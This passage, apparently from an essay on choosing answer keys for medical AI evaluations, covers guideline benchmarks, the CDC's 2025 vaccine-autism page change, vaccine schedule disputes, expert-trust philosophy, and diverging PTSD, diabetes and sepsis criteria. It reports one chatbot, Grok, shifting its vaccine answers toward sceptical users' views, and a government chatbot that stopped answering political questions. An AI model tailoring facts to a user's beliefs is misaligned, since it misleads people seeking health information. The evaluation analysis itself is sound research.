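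These are the kind of shared mistakes that earn undeserved points if the evaluator has not updated the key either.

Guan and colleagues also asked the models for the older advice directly, naming the guideline and the year of its earlier edition. Accuracy was 25–54% of what it had been for current advice. The models could often state a recommendation but not when it applied. Naming the edition makes a question fairer but also harder, because a correct answer then requires the history of the advice as well as its content.

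### Choosing between guidelines

Several guidelines often cover the same condition. Three test sets deal with this in very different ways.

| Test set | Guidelines used | What happens when several cover one question |
|---|---|---|
| Bergamaschi and colleagues | 436 monographs from one publisher | The publisher's editors have already combined them, with separate US and international keys for some topics |
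| Ding and colleagues | Ten British guidelines | The set has only one guideline per condition, so conflicts do not arise |
| Tan and colleagues | 3,418 guidelines from nine countries or regions and two international bodies | Each recommendation gets its own conversation and its own expected answer |

*Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the smallest of the three. Clinicians helped choose ten guidelines for their relevance to general practice. A model picked about ten specific, usable statements from each guideline and wrote five patient cases for each statement, which produced roughly 500 questions. Leaving out vague recommendations made the answers easier to score but also removed many of the situations where a doctor has to use judgement.

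The researchers gave each model the guideline and told it to quote the exact words that answered the question. They then scored it mainly by how closely its wording overlapped with the reference answer, which mostly measures whether a model can find and copy the right passage. On one such measure, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.62 and GPT-5 scored 0.54, but a clinician who examined GPT-5's two worst answers found that one contained the right information along with a lot of extra text. The guidelines date from 2011 to 2021, so even an accurate quotation may be out of date.

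Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) aimed for breadth instead in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They started their benchmark, CPGBench, with 6,115 documents from health departments, hospitals, medical societies and guideline platforms. They used GPT-4o to remove weaker documents, such as consensus statements and position papers, which left 4,792. Of these, 3,418 had been published since 2015. The researchers extracted 32,155 recommendations from this final set and generated one conversation for each.

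This avoids choosing between conflicting guidelines, but it can put contradictions into the answer key. If a German and a Canadian guideline answer the same question differently, a model that gives the same answer in both conversations will be marked wrong in one of them. It can't tell which answer is expected unless the conversation reveals the country. Two editions of one society's guideline from the same decade could cause the same problem. The overall score also depends on how many recommendations the researchers happened to collect from each place. Canada supplied 22.3% of them and the United States 13.3%.

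The eight models in the study, released between April 2024 and August 2025, followed 22–63% of the recommendations. They could identify the content of a recommendation in 71–90% of conversations, but gave the correct title of the guideline in only 4–30%. Naming the guideline would make conflicts between guidelines easier to handle. An evaluator could accept any answer that follows a current guideline, provided the model names it and it applies to the patient.

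### Following the guideline and being right

Guideline-based scores measure whether an answer follows the guideline, but the right answer for a particular patient can differ from it.

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's treatment recommendations with those of a German hospital's tumour board, the meeting at which specialists agree on each patient's treatment. The 30 patients had undergone surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient, using the edition in force on the day the board met. ChatGPT had access to the guidelines and answered each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

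ChatGPT and the board each fully matched the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases. Both did so in 17 cases, only ChatGPT in four, only the board in four, and neither in five. If the two had chosen their nine departures independently, they would have shared about 2.7 on average, and five or more about 6% of the time. Departures from the guidelines therefore seem more likely for some patients than for others, but 30 cases are too few to be sure.

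The 70% score for the hospital's own specialists does not necessarily mean that they were wrong 30% of the time. Krollmann and colleagues point out that a board may depart from a guideline because of a patient's other illnesses or because a treatment is not feasible. Some departures may still have been mistakes, but the study did not follow the patients' outcomes, so it cannot show which ones.

Some of ChatGPT's answers were counted as errors because the key listed only one plan where the guideline allows more than one. The 90 individual answers contained 14 major deviations. Six of these were recommendations for further treatment after surgery in bowel cancer patients for whom the guideline allows either treatment or surveillance. Counting those six answers as acceptable would raise the share of full matches from 74% to 81%.

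The difference between guideline adherence and clinical judgement is larger in Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*. Their system recommended either a high flow of oxygen through the nose or ventilation without a breathing tube, usually through a mask, for intensive-care patients. Three critical-care physicians reviewed 20 cases that the researchers had selected to challenge the system. They found 19 of the 20 recommendations (95%) consistent with the guidelines but agreed overall with only 13 (65%), so they did not agree with at least six recommendations that followed the guidelines.

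Some of these patients had conditions that can make mask ventilation unsafe, such as vomiting blood or an altered mental state. The guidelines may be only partly responsible, because the system worked from a summary that covered contraindications only briefly. In other cases either treatment was acceptable. The physicians also differed among themselves, agreeing with 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations respectively. An answer key based on one physician's judgement instead of the guidelines would therefore have depended on which physician was chosen.

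An answer can match its guideline and still be false. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes ten rheumatology chatbots for patients, each limited to the latest valid German guideline on one disease. One chatbot stated that no JAK inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. This agreed with its guideline, but regulators had since approved some, and one user named two of them in feedback. An evaluator using that guideline as the answer key would have marked the chatbot right and the user wrong.

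Automated ratings of all 6,291 answers suggest that the reverse was more common. The grader rated 79.1% of the answers fully correct but only 45.0% fully supported by the guideline passages that the chatbot had retrieved. If both figures are accurate, at least 34% of the answers were correct without full support from those passages. The exact share is uncertain, because the grader's adherence ratings agreed only weakly with a physician's. Still, many questions from patients probably have good answers that the relevant guideline does not contain.

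### Scoring only the strong recommendations

Guideline committees often indicate how firmly they hold a recommendation. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and the panel lowers the rating if, for example, the trials were biased, small or inconsistent. Evidence from observational studies usually starts as low, but the panel can raise the rating, for instance if the effect is very large.

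Recommendations are either strong or weak, and many panels call weak ones "conditional". To decide the strength, the panel considers the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and often cost. A strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment. A conditional one means that most would, but many reasonably would not. Good evidence does not always lead to a strong recommendation. In the guidelines that Lu and colleagues used, for example, mask ventilation for breathing failure after surgery has a conditional recommendation based on evidence of moderate certainty.

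One proposal is to score models only on the strong recommendations. For weaker ones, the committee itself expects doctors and patients to differ, so it seems unfair to mark one choice wrong. This would also remove many of the optional branches that caused problems in the cancer study.

A small study of back pain allows a rough test, because its chatbot answers can be rescored under different rules. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025) used nine recommendations on which at least 80% of the relevant guidelines agreed. Reviewers sorted each chatbot's advice into "should do", "could do", "do not do" or "uncertain" and checked whether it matched the guidelines. Three recommendations were "should do", five were "do not do", and only one, exercise therapy, was the weaker "could do". The chatbots date from 2024,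 so their original scores are of historical interest only.

| Chatbot | All nine, as published | Without the weak recommendation | All nine, for or against only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 67% | 75% | 78% |
| Gemini | 63% | 71% | 75% |
| Copilot | 44% | 50% | 78% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33% | 38% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 33% | 38% | 67% |
| Claude | 33% | 38% | 56% |

Gemini did not answer one question, so its percentages exclude it. The "do not do" category does not distinguish strong from weak recommendations, so the second column keeps all five in that category.

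Dropping the weak recommendation raises every score by 4 to 9 points and leaves the ranking unchanged. It also hides the only mistake that all six chatbots made on the same question, which was telling patients that they *should* do exercise therapy when the guidelines only suggest it. Knowing the guideline includes knowing that a treatment is optional, and a patient who is told "you should" may never learn that there was a choice.

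Ignoring the strength of recommendations, as in the last column, moves Copilot from third place to a tie for first, because several of its errors were firm advice presented as optional. With only nine questions, each answer is worth 11 points, so none of these rankings means much, but they show how far the result can depend on how strength is scored.

It seems better to keep conditional recommendations and change how they are scored. For the cancer patients choosing between further treatment and surveillance, a rubric could accept either plan, give credit for explaining the alternative, and deduct points for presenting one plan as mandatory. CPGBench already records the strength and level of evidence for its recommendations, so an evaluator could report separate scores for strong and conditional advice.

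Restricting the key to strong recommendations would not remove the panel's values from it either. A panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for example when a treatment might prevent death and has few serious harms. Panels at medical societies and government health agencies would also still disagree when they weigh the same trials differently. For the 46-year-old woman with diabetes, the evaluator would still have to choose between the American and British thresholds. The chatbot's outdated claim about JAK inhibitors concerned a drug approval, which has no grade, so only a newer source could have corrected it.

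## When an official body departs from the scientific consensus

Guideline committees usually change their advice because the evidence has changed, so evaluators can usually rely on the latest edition. In November 2025, however, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its position on vaccines and autism without new evidence of a link. An evaluator who updated an answer key to match the agency's website would have replaced a correct entry with a misleading one.

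### The page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's page on vaccines and autism began by stating that studies had shown no link between the two. A large heading below read "Vaccines do not cause autism." That day the agency added a sentence at the top calling the heading "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that researchers have not ruled out that vaccines given to infants cause autism. The heading stayed but gained an asterisk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*. A note explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, had cast the deciding vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary after Kennedy promised not to erode public confidence in vaccines.

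Kennedy's department defended the change by saying health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for American children's doctors, replied that the research clearly shows no link and called on the CDC to stop amplifying false claims. Debra Houry, the CDC's chief medical officer until August 2025, said the agency's scientists had taken no part in the decision, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

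Suppose that a 50-question test of vaccine knowledge uses the CDC as its reference standard, and that five of the answers depend on this page. A model that answered all 50 questions correctly would have scored 100% on 18 November and 90% two days later with the same answers. A model that differed only on those five questions, by telling parents that a link was possible, would have gone from 90% to 100%.

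The answer key might even have depended on which line of the page its writer copied, since the heading and the opening sentence now contradicted each other. Software that rebuilds a key whenever the source text changes, as Google's researchers rebuilt theirs for revised monographs, would have processed the reversal like any other update. To catch it, someone has to ask what new evidence led to the change.

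The correct answer also depends on how the question is worded. The correct answer to "What is the CDC's position on vaccines and autism?" changed on 19 November, but the correct answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" stayed the same.

### What the studies show

By CIDRAP News's count, researchers in seven countries have done 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism since 1998, covering 5.6 million people. They found no link.

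In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues published one of the largest studies of autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. It covered 657,461 Danish children, about 1% of whom had an autism diagnosis. Vaccinated children were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 15% decrease to a 2% increase, including no effect. A 2% increase would be about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. A larger study would narrow the interval, but no study can shrink it to a single point and so rule out every possible effect. If that were the standard for calling a claim evidence-based, no claim that one thing does not cause another could ever meet it.

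The new wording is easier to defend if it refers only to particular vaccines given in the first year of life, because researchers have studied these less than MMR. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between MMR and autism. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it found too little evidence to decide either way. But a shortage of studies on one vaccine is not evidence of harm, and researchers have since filled part of the gap. Many infant vaccines contain aluminium, and a Danish study of about 1.2 million children, published in 2025, found no increase in autism among those who had received more of it from vaccines.

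The rewritten page also noted that autism diagnoses rose as infants received more vaccines. Many other things also increased over those decades, and several researchers attribute the rise in diagnoses to a broader definition of autism and better monitoring.

By August 2026, Kennedy's own research programme had passed its deadline without producing evidence of a link between vaccines and autism, according to KFF Health News' *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026). President Trump was nonetheless publicly blaming vaccines for the rise in autism. On the available evidence, an answer key should mark "no, vaccines do not cause autism" as correct. A good rubric might also reward an answer that explains how small an effect would have to be for the studies to miss it.

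### The split over the childhood schedule

The federal government then disagreed with the medical societies on a different kind of question, which vaccines every child should get. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by its routine childhood recommendations from 18 to 11. Three weeks later the AAP published its own schedule, breaking with the CDC for the first time in 30 years, and at least 28 state health departments said they would follow it, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule* (2026) reports. By March, 30 states had stopped using the CDC as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines, according to KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026).

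On 16 March a federal judge suspended the January schedule, the appointments of new members to the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and all the votes those members had taken. He found that the health department had probably broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make such decisions (CIDRAP News, *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy*). The government appealed in April.

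On 10 August the president signed an order that again recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children. Influenza and COVID-19 vaccines fall under shared clinical decision-making, in which doctor and family decide together. Medical Economics' *Trump signs executive order calling for split MMR, one vaccine per visit* (2026) notes that the order lists hepatitis A and B in two categories without explanation, so it can't be turned into an unambiguous answer key. According to AJMC (2026), the order brings back the suspended list by another legal route and so leaves the court case unresolved.

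These changes would have had the following effect for a model that says "Every child over six months should get a flu vaccine each year."

| Period | Federal position | Mark under a federal key | Mark under an AAP key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 January 2026 | Recommended for all | Right | Right |
| 5 January to 16 March | Doctor and family decide | Wrong | Right |
| 16 March to 10 August | January change suspended | Right | Right |
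| From the order of 10 August | Doctor and family decide | Wrong | Right |

The answer's mark under the federal key changes three times in just over seven months. None of the changes reflects a discovery about influenza, and the one in March came from a procedural ruling.

The absence of a link between vaccines and autism is a scientific fact, but the AAP's schedule also involves judgment. The AAP bases it on a continuing review of research on each vaccine, according to its parents' guide, *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026), but any schedule also requires a decision about how much benefit justifies vaccinating everyone. The federal assessment behind the January cuts examined other countries' schedules, public trust and vaccine safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). Countries that agree about a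 vaccine's safety can still recommend it to different groups. A question about the schedule therefore needs to specify an authority and a date, and in the United States it now often needs to specify a state as well.

### Three standards for a health chatbot

Evaluators have chosen reference standards that would be affected very differently if an official body departed from the scientific consensus. PubHealthBench, discussed earlier, treats official guidance as correct. Its 7,929 multiple-choice questions come from 687 UK government documents. A language model wrote each question from a single passage, which determines the correct answer.

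In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), Feldman, Harris and colleagues used 760 of the questions without answer options and had an automated grader judge the free-text answers. The grader sees the official passage and a reference answer, and applies four criteria:

- faithfulness: the answer adds no claims or advice that the guidance does not contain
- completeness: it includes the key points of the guidance that the question calls for
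- factual consistency: the parts that relate to the guidance reflect its meaning accurately
- clarity: it is focused and easy to follow

None of these criteria measures whether the guidance is true. A model that corrected an error in the passage would lose the mark for faithfulness, and perhaps for factual consistency. This is reasonable when the purpose is to stop a government chatbot from inventing advice. Feldman and colleagues also found that the automated grader matched two human reviewers best on faithfulness and completeness, and less reliably on factual consistency, so the more dependable criteria are the ones that measure how closely an answer follows its source.

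The method works well when the source is good. In the best set-up, the search system placed the right passage among its top ten results 99% of the time. But an American version of the benchmark, built the same way from the CDC's website, would have given models the rewritten autism page and then marked answers that repeated it as correct.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used the scientific consensus as the standard and fixed it before collecting any data. It scored answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 ("safe and effective"), with 10 as the target. Six AI systems talked with scripted users who ranged from strongly sceptical of vaccines to strongly accepting of the evidence, or who revealed no view. Each user asked about vaccine safety and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

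When users revealed nothing, four of the systems averaged between 9.6 and 10, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 8.4 and Grok 4.3 averaged 7.0. Grok's answers also shifted towards the views of sceptical users, averaging 5.2 with the strongly sceptical and 3.7 with the moderately sceptical. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position in 47% of its answers to strong sceptics, but almost always took one with everyone else. Claude scored at least 9.87 with every user who stated a view, so its 8.4 is unlikely to reflect doubt about vaccines. It might reflect caveats about rare side effects, which can lower the score on a scale with "safe and effective" at the top.

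A single model, GPT-5.5, graded all the vaccine answers, including its own. Small differences between systems therefore deserve little weight, but Grok's drop of more than three points is too large to dismiss on that basis. Timoneda had fixed the target in advance, so a change to a government website during the study could not have changed it. The scale combines many claims about vaccines, so the scores do not show how any system would answer a parent who asked specifically about autism.

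The third case is America.gov, a chatbot for questions to the federal government, whose makers chose its sources before anyone evaluated it. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026 and promised answers "only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) describes how its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and journalist Céline Gounder (2026) put 37 questions to it about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On launch day Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", but a chatbot confined to his agencies' pages can't give a second opinion on those agencies' advice.

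Anyone marking a test like Gounder's can compare the chatbot's answers with either the official page or the research. A chatbot that accurately repeats the CDC's new wording on autism is right by the first standard but misleading by the second. It would be best to report both marks, because a chatbot that misquotes a sound page needs better software, while one that accurately repeats an unsound page needs a different source.

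Even "official sources" can contain more than one position. The US government's chatbot initially contradicted the president on several subjects, including his false claim to have won the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering some political questions. Legum calls this censorship, while The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports speculation that the administration had intervened. An evaluator who scored only the questions the chatbot answered would have missed the change, whatever its cause. Evaluators need to count refusals separately, as in Timoneda's audit.

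### How an outsider can tell which authority to believe

Most evaluators can't settle a dispute in epidemiology for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other. He lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
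- how many other experts agree with each side
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Numbers are easy to misuse, because agreement counts only to the extent that it is independent. Goldman makes the point with probabilities. Suppose one expert has endorsed a claim, and a second now does the same. The odds that the claim is true change as follows:

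new odds = old odds × P(second endorses | claim true, first endorses) ÷ P(second endorses | claim false, first endorses)

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 1, and each expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. The first endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 1. If the second expert judges independently and also endorses it, the odds rise to 9 to 1. But if the second expert is a loyal follower who would endorse whatever the first endorsed, true or false, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

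By this reasoning, 28 state health departments that adopt the AAP's schedule do not add 28 scientific judgements in its favour. Several federal agencies under one health secretary may likewise count as one opinion. The 40 studies of autism are better evidence, because teams in different countries collected much of the data separately. But researchers read one another's work and often use similar methods, so the studies are not fully independent, and multiplying the odds once for each study would overstate the evidence.

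Credentials are a less clear guide. The CDC had a high reputation for nearly 80 years because of its scientists' work, so an outsider in November 2025 might reasonably have trusted it over its critics. But if Houry's account in CIDRAP News is right and those scientists had no part in the new page, the agency's reputation is weak evidence that the page is reliable.

Kennedy founded Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, and he has accused the AAP of taking money from vaccine manufacturers. An outsider who looked only at motives might distrust both. The results from Denmark are harder to explain by motive, because Danish researchers gain nothing from the AAP's funding.

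The arguments and the track record are more decisive. An outsider can see without training in epidemiology that "studies have not ruled out the possibility" would apply to almost anything. A layperson could also check Kennedy's promise to identify the causes of autism by a set date, which passed without an answer. A missed deadline is a reason to give less weight to the next promise, though it does not prove a theory wrong.

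In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), Boaz Miller argues that we should trust a consensus when the best explanation for it is that the experts know the answer. The main alternative explanations are shared interests, social pressure and luck, and Miller gives three conditions that make them less plausible. The experts should use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, which he calls social calibration. Their evidence should come from different methods that seem to support the same conclusion. They should also be socially diverse, with different backgrounds and interests.

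The consensus on autism meets the second condition well. Researchers have followed individual children and have also studied what happens when a country stops using a vaccine. Japan stopped giving MMR in 1993, and Hideo Honda and colleagues found in 2005 that autism diagnoses in Yokohama had kept rising among children born afterwards. That study has different weaknesses from the Danish studies, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain both results.

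The people who agree are also fairly diverse, including researchers in seven countries, the AAP, the Autistic Self-Advocacy Network and Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor. Calibration is good but imperfect, because the definition of autism has widened over the decades and "vaccines" can mean one injection or the whole schedule. An evaluator can avoid most of this ambiguity by naming the vaccine in the question.

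Neither set of criteria works as well on the schedule. The AAP and the federal government disagree partly about what a recommendation is for, and a track record in predicting facts does not show whose priorities are right. The criteria help even less with the dispute over whether 134/84 is hypertension. Goldman's five sources would not clearly favor either the American or the European committees, and Miller's conditions cannot be applied because there is no consensus on the cut-off to test.

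They can also fail on a question of fact when the research is new. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Many specialists in infection control took a similar view, while scientists who study airborne particles disagreed. The two groups also used "airborne" in different senses, so the dispute lacked the calibration that Miller asks for. An outsider who relied on credentials and official standing would probably have sided with the WHO, which later changed its position. An answer key written at that time should have listed "uncertain" as the answer and given credit for explaining why.

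An evaluator should therefore not assume that an official body is wrong whenever it departs from the majority, because it may have seen new evidence first. The autism case was clear because the consensus rested on many kinds of studies and the CDC offered no new evidence that could overturn them.

### Truthfulness in federal purchasing rules

The US government has also set requirements for truthful AI. Under a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

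The order's truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. The model must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its ideological neutrality principle requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

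In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued guidance on applying the order. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts. They must also obtain documentation from vendors, including rules on acceptable use and a description of the model, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency may ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own tests for bias.

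These rules define truthfulness without naming a reference standard. An agency still has to choose the questions, write the answer key and decide how many wrong answers to allow. On most subjects this is sensible, because no executive order could list the correct answer to every question a civil servant might ask.

Evaluators could apply the order differently to the question of whether vaccines cause autism. One who takes "scientific inquiry" to mean the published research would require the model to answer that they do not. Another might require the model to acknowledge uncertainty because the CDC contradicts the research. That second reading depends on treating the CDC's page as "reliable information", a term the order does not define. If the health department were buying the model, the officials choosing the answer key would answer to the same secretary as the agency that rewrote the page.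 Goldman's question about experts' interests would then apply to the evaluators too.

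## Diagnostic criteria as the answer key

Whether a patient has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) depends partly on the published criteria, because no blood test or scan can contradict them. By contrast, nothing an agency publishes affects whether vaccines cause autism. *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Raballo, Ravenda and Mira, 2025) points out that psychiatrists work mainly from what patients tell them, while many other doctors can rely on laboratory tests and imaging. When a committee rewrites the criteria for a psychiatric condition, some people gain the diagnosis and others lose it, even though their health hasn't changed.

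Some diagnostic criteria are still better than others. Researchers test them by checking whether the people who meet them have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatments or have relatives with the same condition. These checks may rule out bad definitions, but they often leave more than one that is defensible. Psychiatric manuals can differ on which symptoms to count, whereas the blood-pressure committees agreed on what to measure and differed only on the cut-off.

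### PTSD in two manuals

DSM-5-TR is the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. ICD-11 is the eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*, which covers all of medicine. The DSM-5-TR criteria in the table come from Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024), and the ICD-11 criteria come from a textbook chapter, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)*.

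| Requirement | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence | Anything the person experienced as extremely threatening or horrific, which can include bullying or stalking |
| Re-experiencing | At least 1 of 5 symptoms, including distressing memories | Flashbacks, memories or nightmares in which the event seems to happen again now |
| Avoidance | At least 1 of 2 symptoms | Avoiding memories or reminders of the event |
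| Beliefs and mood | At least 2 of 7 symptoms | None required |
| Arousal | At least 2 of 6 symptoms, including poor sleep and concentration | A sense of current threat, such as being constantly on guard or easily startled |
| Duration | More than a month | At least several weeks |

The committees had different aims. ICD-11 keeps to symptoms that distinguish PTSD from other disorders, while the American list also covers common symptoms that people with depression or anxiety share. The longer list allows far more ways to qualify. Counting every combination that meets the four American symptom requirements gives

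(2⁵ − 1) × (2² − 1) × (2⁷ − 1 − 7) × (2⁶ − 1 − 6) = 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120

Clinicians can assess ICD-11 PTSD with two symptoms for each of its three elements, which gives (2² − 1)³ = 27 combinations.

ICD-11 also has a separate diagnosis of complex PTSD. It requires everything that PTSD requires, plus lasting trouble controlling emotions, persistent beliefs about being worthless or defeated, and difficulty staying close to other people. DSM-5-TR has no such diagnosis, although its PTSD criteria include some of the same symptoms. An AI system that answers "PTSD" for a patient with all of these problems could be right under DSM-5-TR but wrong under ICD-11, where the expected answer is "complex PTSD".

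The choice of diagnostic manual also affects how many people are counted as having a disorder. Among 296 young people with refugee backgrounds in Sweden, *Prevalence and discriminant validity of PTSD and CPTSD in a community sample* found probable PTSD in 24.1% under DSM-5, the edition before the text revision. Under ICD-11, the figures were 7.1% for PTSD and 10.8% for complex PTSD. Most of the difference between the two manuals disappears when complex PTSD is included. Without it, DSM-5 appears to cover more than three times as many people as ICD-11.

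### Who meets one definition but not the other

Two diagnostic definitions can produce similar totals but disagree about many individuals. Pettrich, Nesterko and Glaesmer (2025), in *The prevalence of traumatic experiences and PTSD according to DSM-5 and ICD-11*, applied both definitions to questionnaires from 2,404 German adults. Each definition was met by 113 people (4.7%), but only 49% of those who met either definition met both, which works out at 74 out of 152. *A comparison of ICD-11 and DSM-5 criteria of PTSD* found more overlap in two groups of Chinese adolescents.

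| Sample | Met both | DSM-5 only | ICD-11 only | Share of all cases that met both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German adults | 74 | 39 | 39 | 49% |
| Chinese adolescents exposed to an earthquake | 47 | 17 | 6 | 67% |
| Chinese vocational school pupils | 51 | 18 | 18 | 59% |

If a model applied DSM-5 perfectly to the German sample and an evaluator scored it with an ICD-11 key, it would score 96.8%, because the two definitions classify 2,326 of the 2,404 people the same way. Yet it would miss 39 of the 113 people who have PTSD under ICD-11, and 39 of its own 113 diagnoses would count as false alarms. The overall score would still be high because most people in the sample don't have PTSD under either definition.

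The German figures are rough because Pettrich and colleagues took the ICD-11 symptoms from a questionnaire designed for DSM-5, did not check duration or impairment, and could not separate out complex PTSD. They also used one list of traumatic events for both definitions, so the comparison misses people whose diagnosis would differ only because of which events count as traumatic. The largest difference they found was in re-experiencing, where ordinary intrusive memories are enough for DSM-5 but not for ICD-11.

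### A patient with two correct diagnoses

The following invented case turns on that difference.

> Four months ago, Marta, 34, was a passenger in a car crash that killed the driver. Since that week, upsetting memories of the crash have come into her mind several times a day. She always knows they are memories and never feels that the crash is happening again. She has no nightmares. She refuses to travel by car. She blames herself for the death because she had asked for the lift, and she has lost interest in seeing friends. She sleeps badly and cannot concentrate, so she has stopped working. She is not jumpy or on the lookout for danger. She takes no drugs, drinks no alcohol and has no other illness.

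Marta has PTSD under DSM-5-TR because she has exactly the six symptoms it requires: one of re-experiencing, one of avoidance, two affecting beliefs and mood, and two of arousal. She meets only the avoidance requirement in ICD-11, because her memories lack the sense that the crash is happening now and she has no sense of current threat. A clinician using ICD-11 would consider depression or adjustment disorder, a less specific reaction to a stressful event.

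Suppose an AI system answers: "This is PTSD. She re-experiences the crash through intrusive memories, avoids cars, blames herself and has withdrawn from friends, and her poor sleep and concentration show heightened arousal." A rubric gives 4 points for correctly concluding whether she has PTSD and 1 point for each required symptom group that the system judges correctly. The answer earns 8 out of 8 with DSM-5-TR as the standard, but only 1 out of 7 (14%) with ICD-11, for avoidance.

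ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR each allow some PTSD diagnoses that the other rules out. For example, a man whose colleagues humiliated him for months, without threatening violence, might have flashbacks, avoid his old workplace and be constantly on guard. ICD-11 allows a PTSD diagnosis if he experienced the humiliation as extremely threatening or horrific. DSM-5-TR does not, because the humiliation involved no actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence.

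### Gestational diabetes and sepsis

The same problem arises with laboratory tests when the diagnosis depends on how doctors interpret them. Gestational diabetes is high blood sugar that first appears in pregnancy. Under the international criteria that the World Health Organization adopted in 2013, a woman has it if her glucose reaches 5.1 millimoles per litre after fasting, 10.0 one hour after a sugary drink, or 8.5 two hours after the drink. Britain's NICE uses thresholds of 5.6 after fasting or 7.8 after two hours. A woman with a fasting reading of 5.3 and a two-hour reading of 7.5 has the condition only under the international criteria. A woman with readings of 4.9 and 8.0 has it only under NICE's, provided her one-hour reading is below 10.0.

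In a New Zealand trial that Caroline Crowther and colleagues published in 2022, doctors tested about 4,000 women for gestational diabetes, using either the international thresholds or higher ones (5.5 mmol/L after fasting or 9.0 mmol/L after two hours). They diagnosed it in 15.3% of women under the international thresholds and 6.1% under the higher ones. If a model applied the international thresholds perfectly and the answer key used the higher ones, about 60% of the model's diagnoses would count as false alarms.

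Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. Under the second international definition, from 2001, researchers usually counted a patient as having sepsis if they had an infection and at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing or an abnormal white-cell count. The third definition, from 2016, requires organ damage, measured as a rise of two or more points on a scale called SOFA. "The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock" argues that the older signs often reflect a normal response to infection.

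John Donnelly and colleagues compared these criteria in 2017, using 2,593 serious infections in American adults. The older signs were present in 59% of the infections, and 42% met the SOFA criterion. A developer who tests a sepsis alarm against the 2001 definition therefore tests it on a different group of patients than one who uses the SOFA criterion, and many of those patients are less ill. Accuracy figures from studies that define sepsis differently are not comparable.

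### Two clinicians with the same manual

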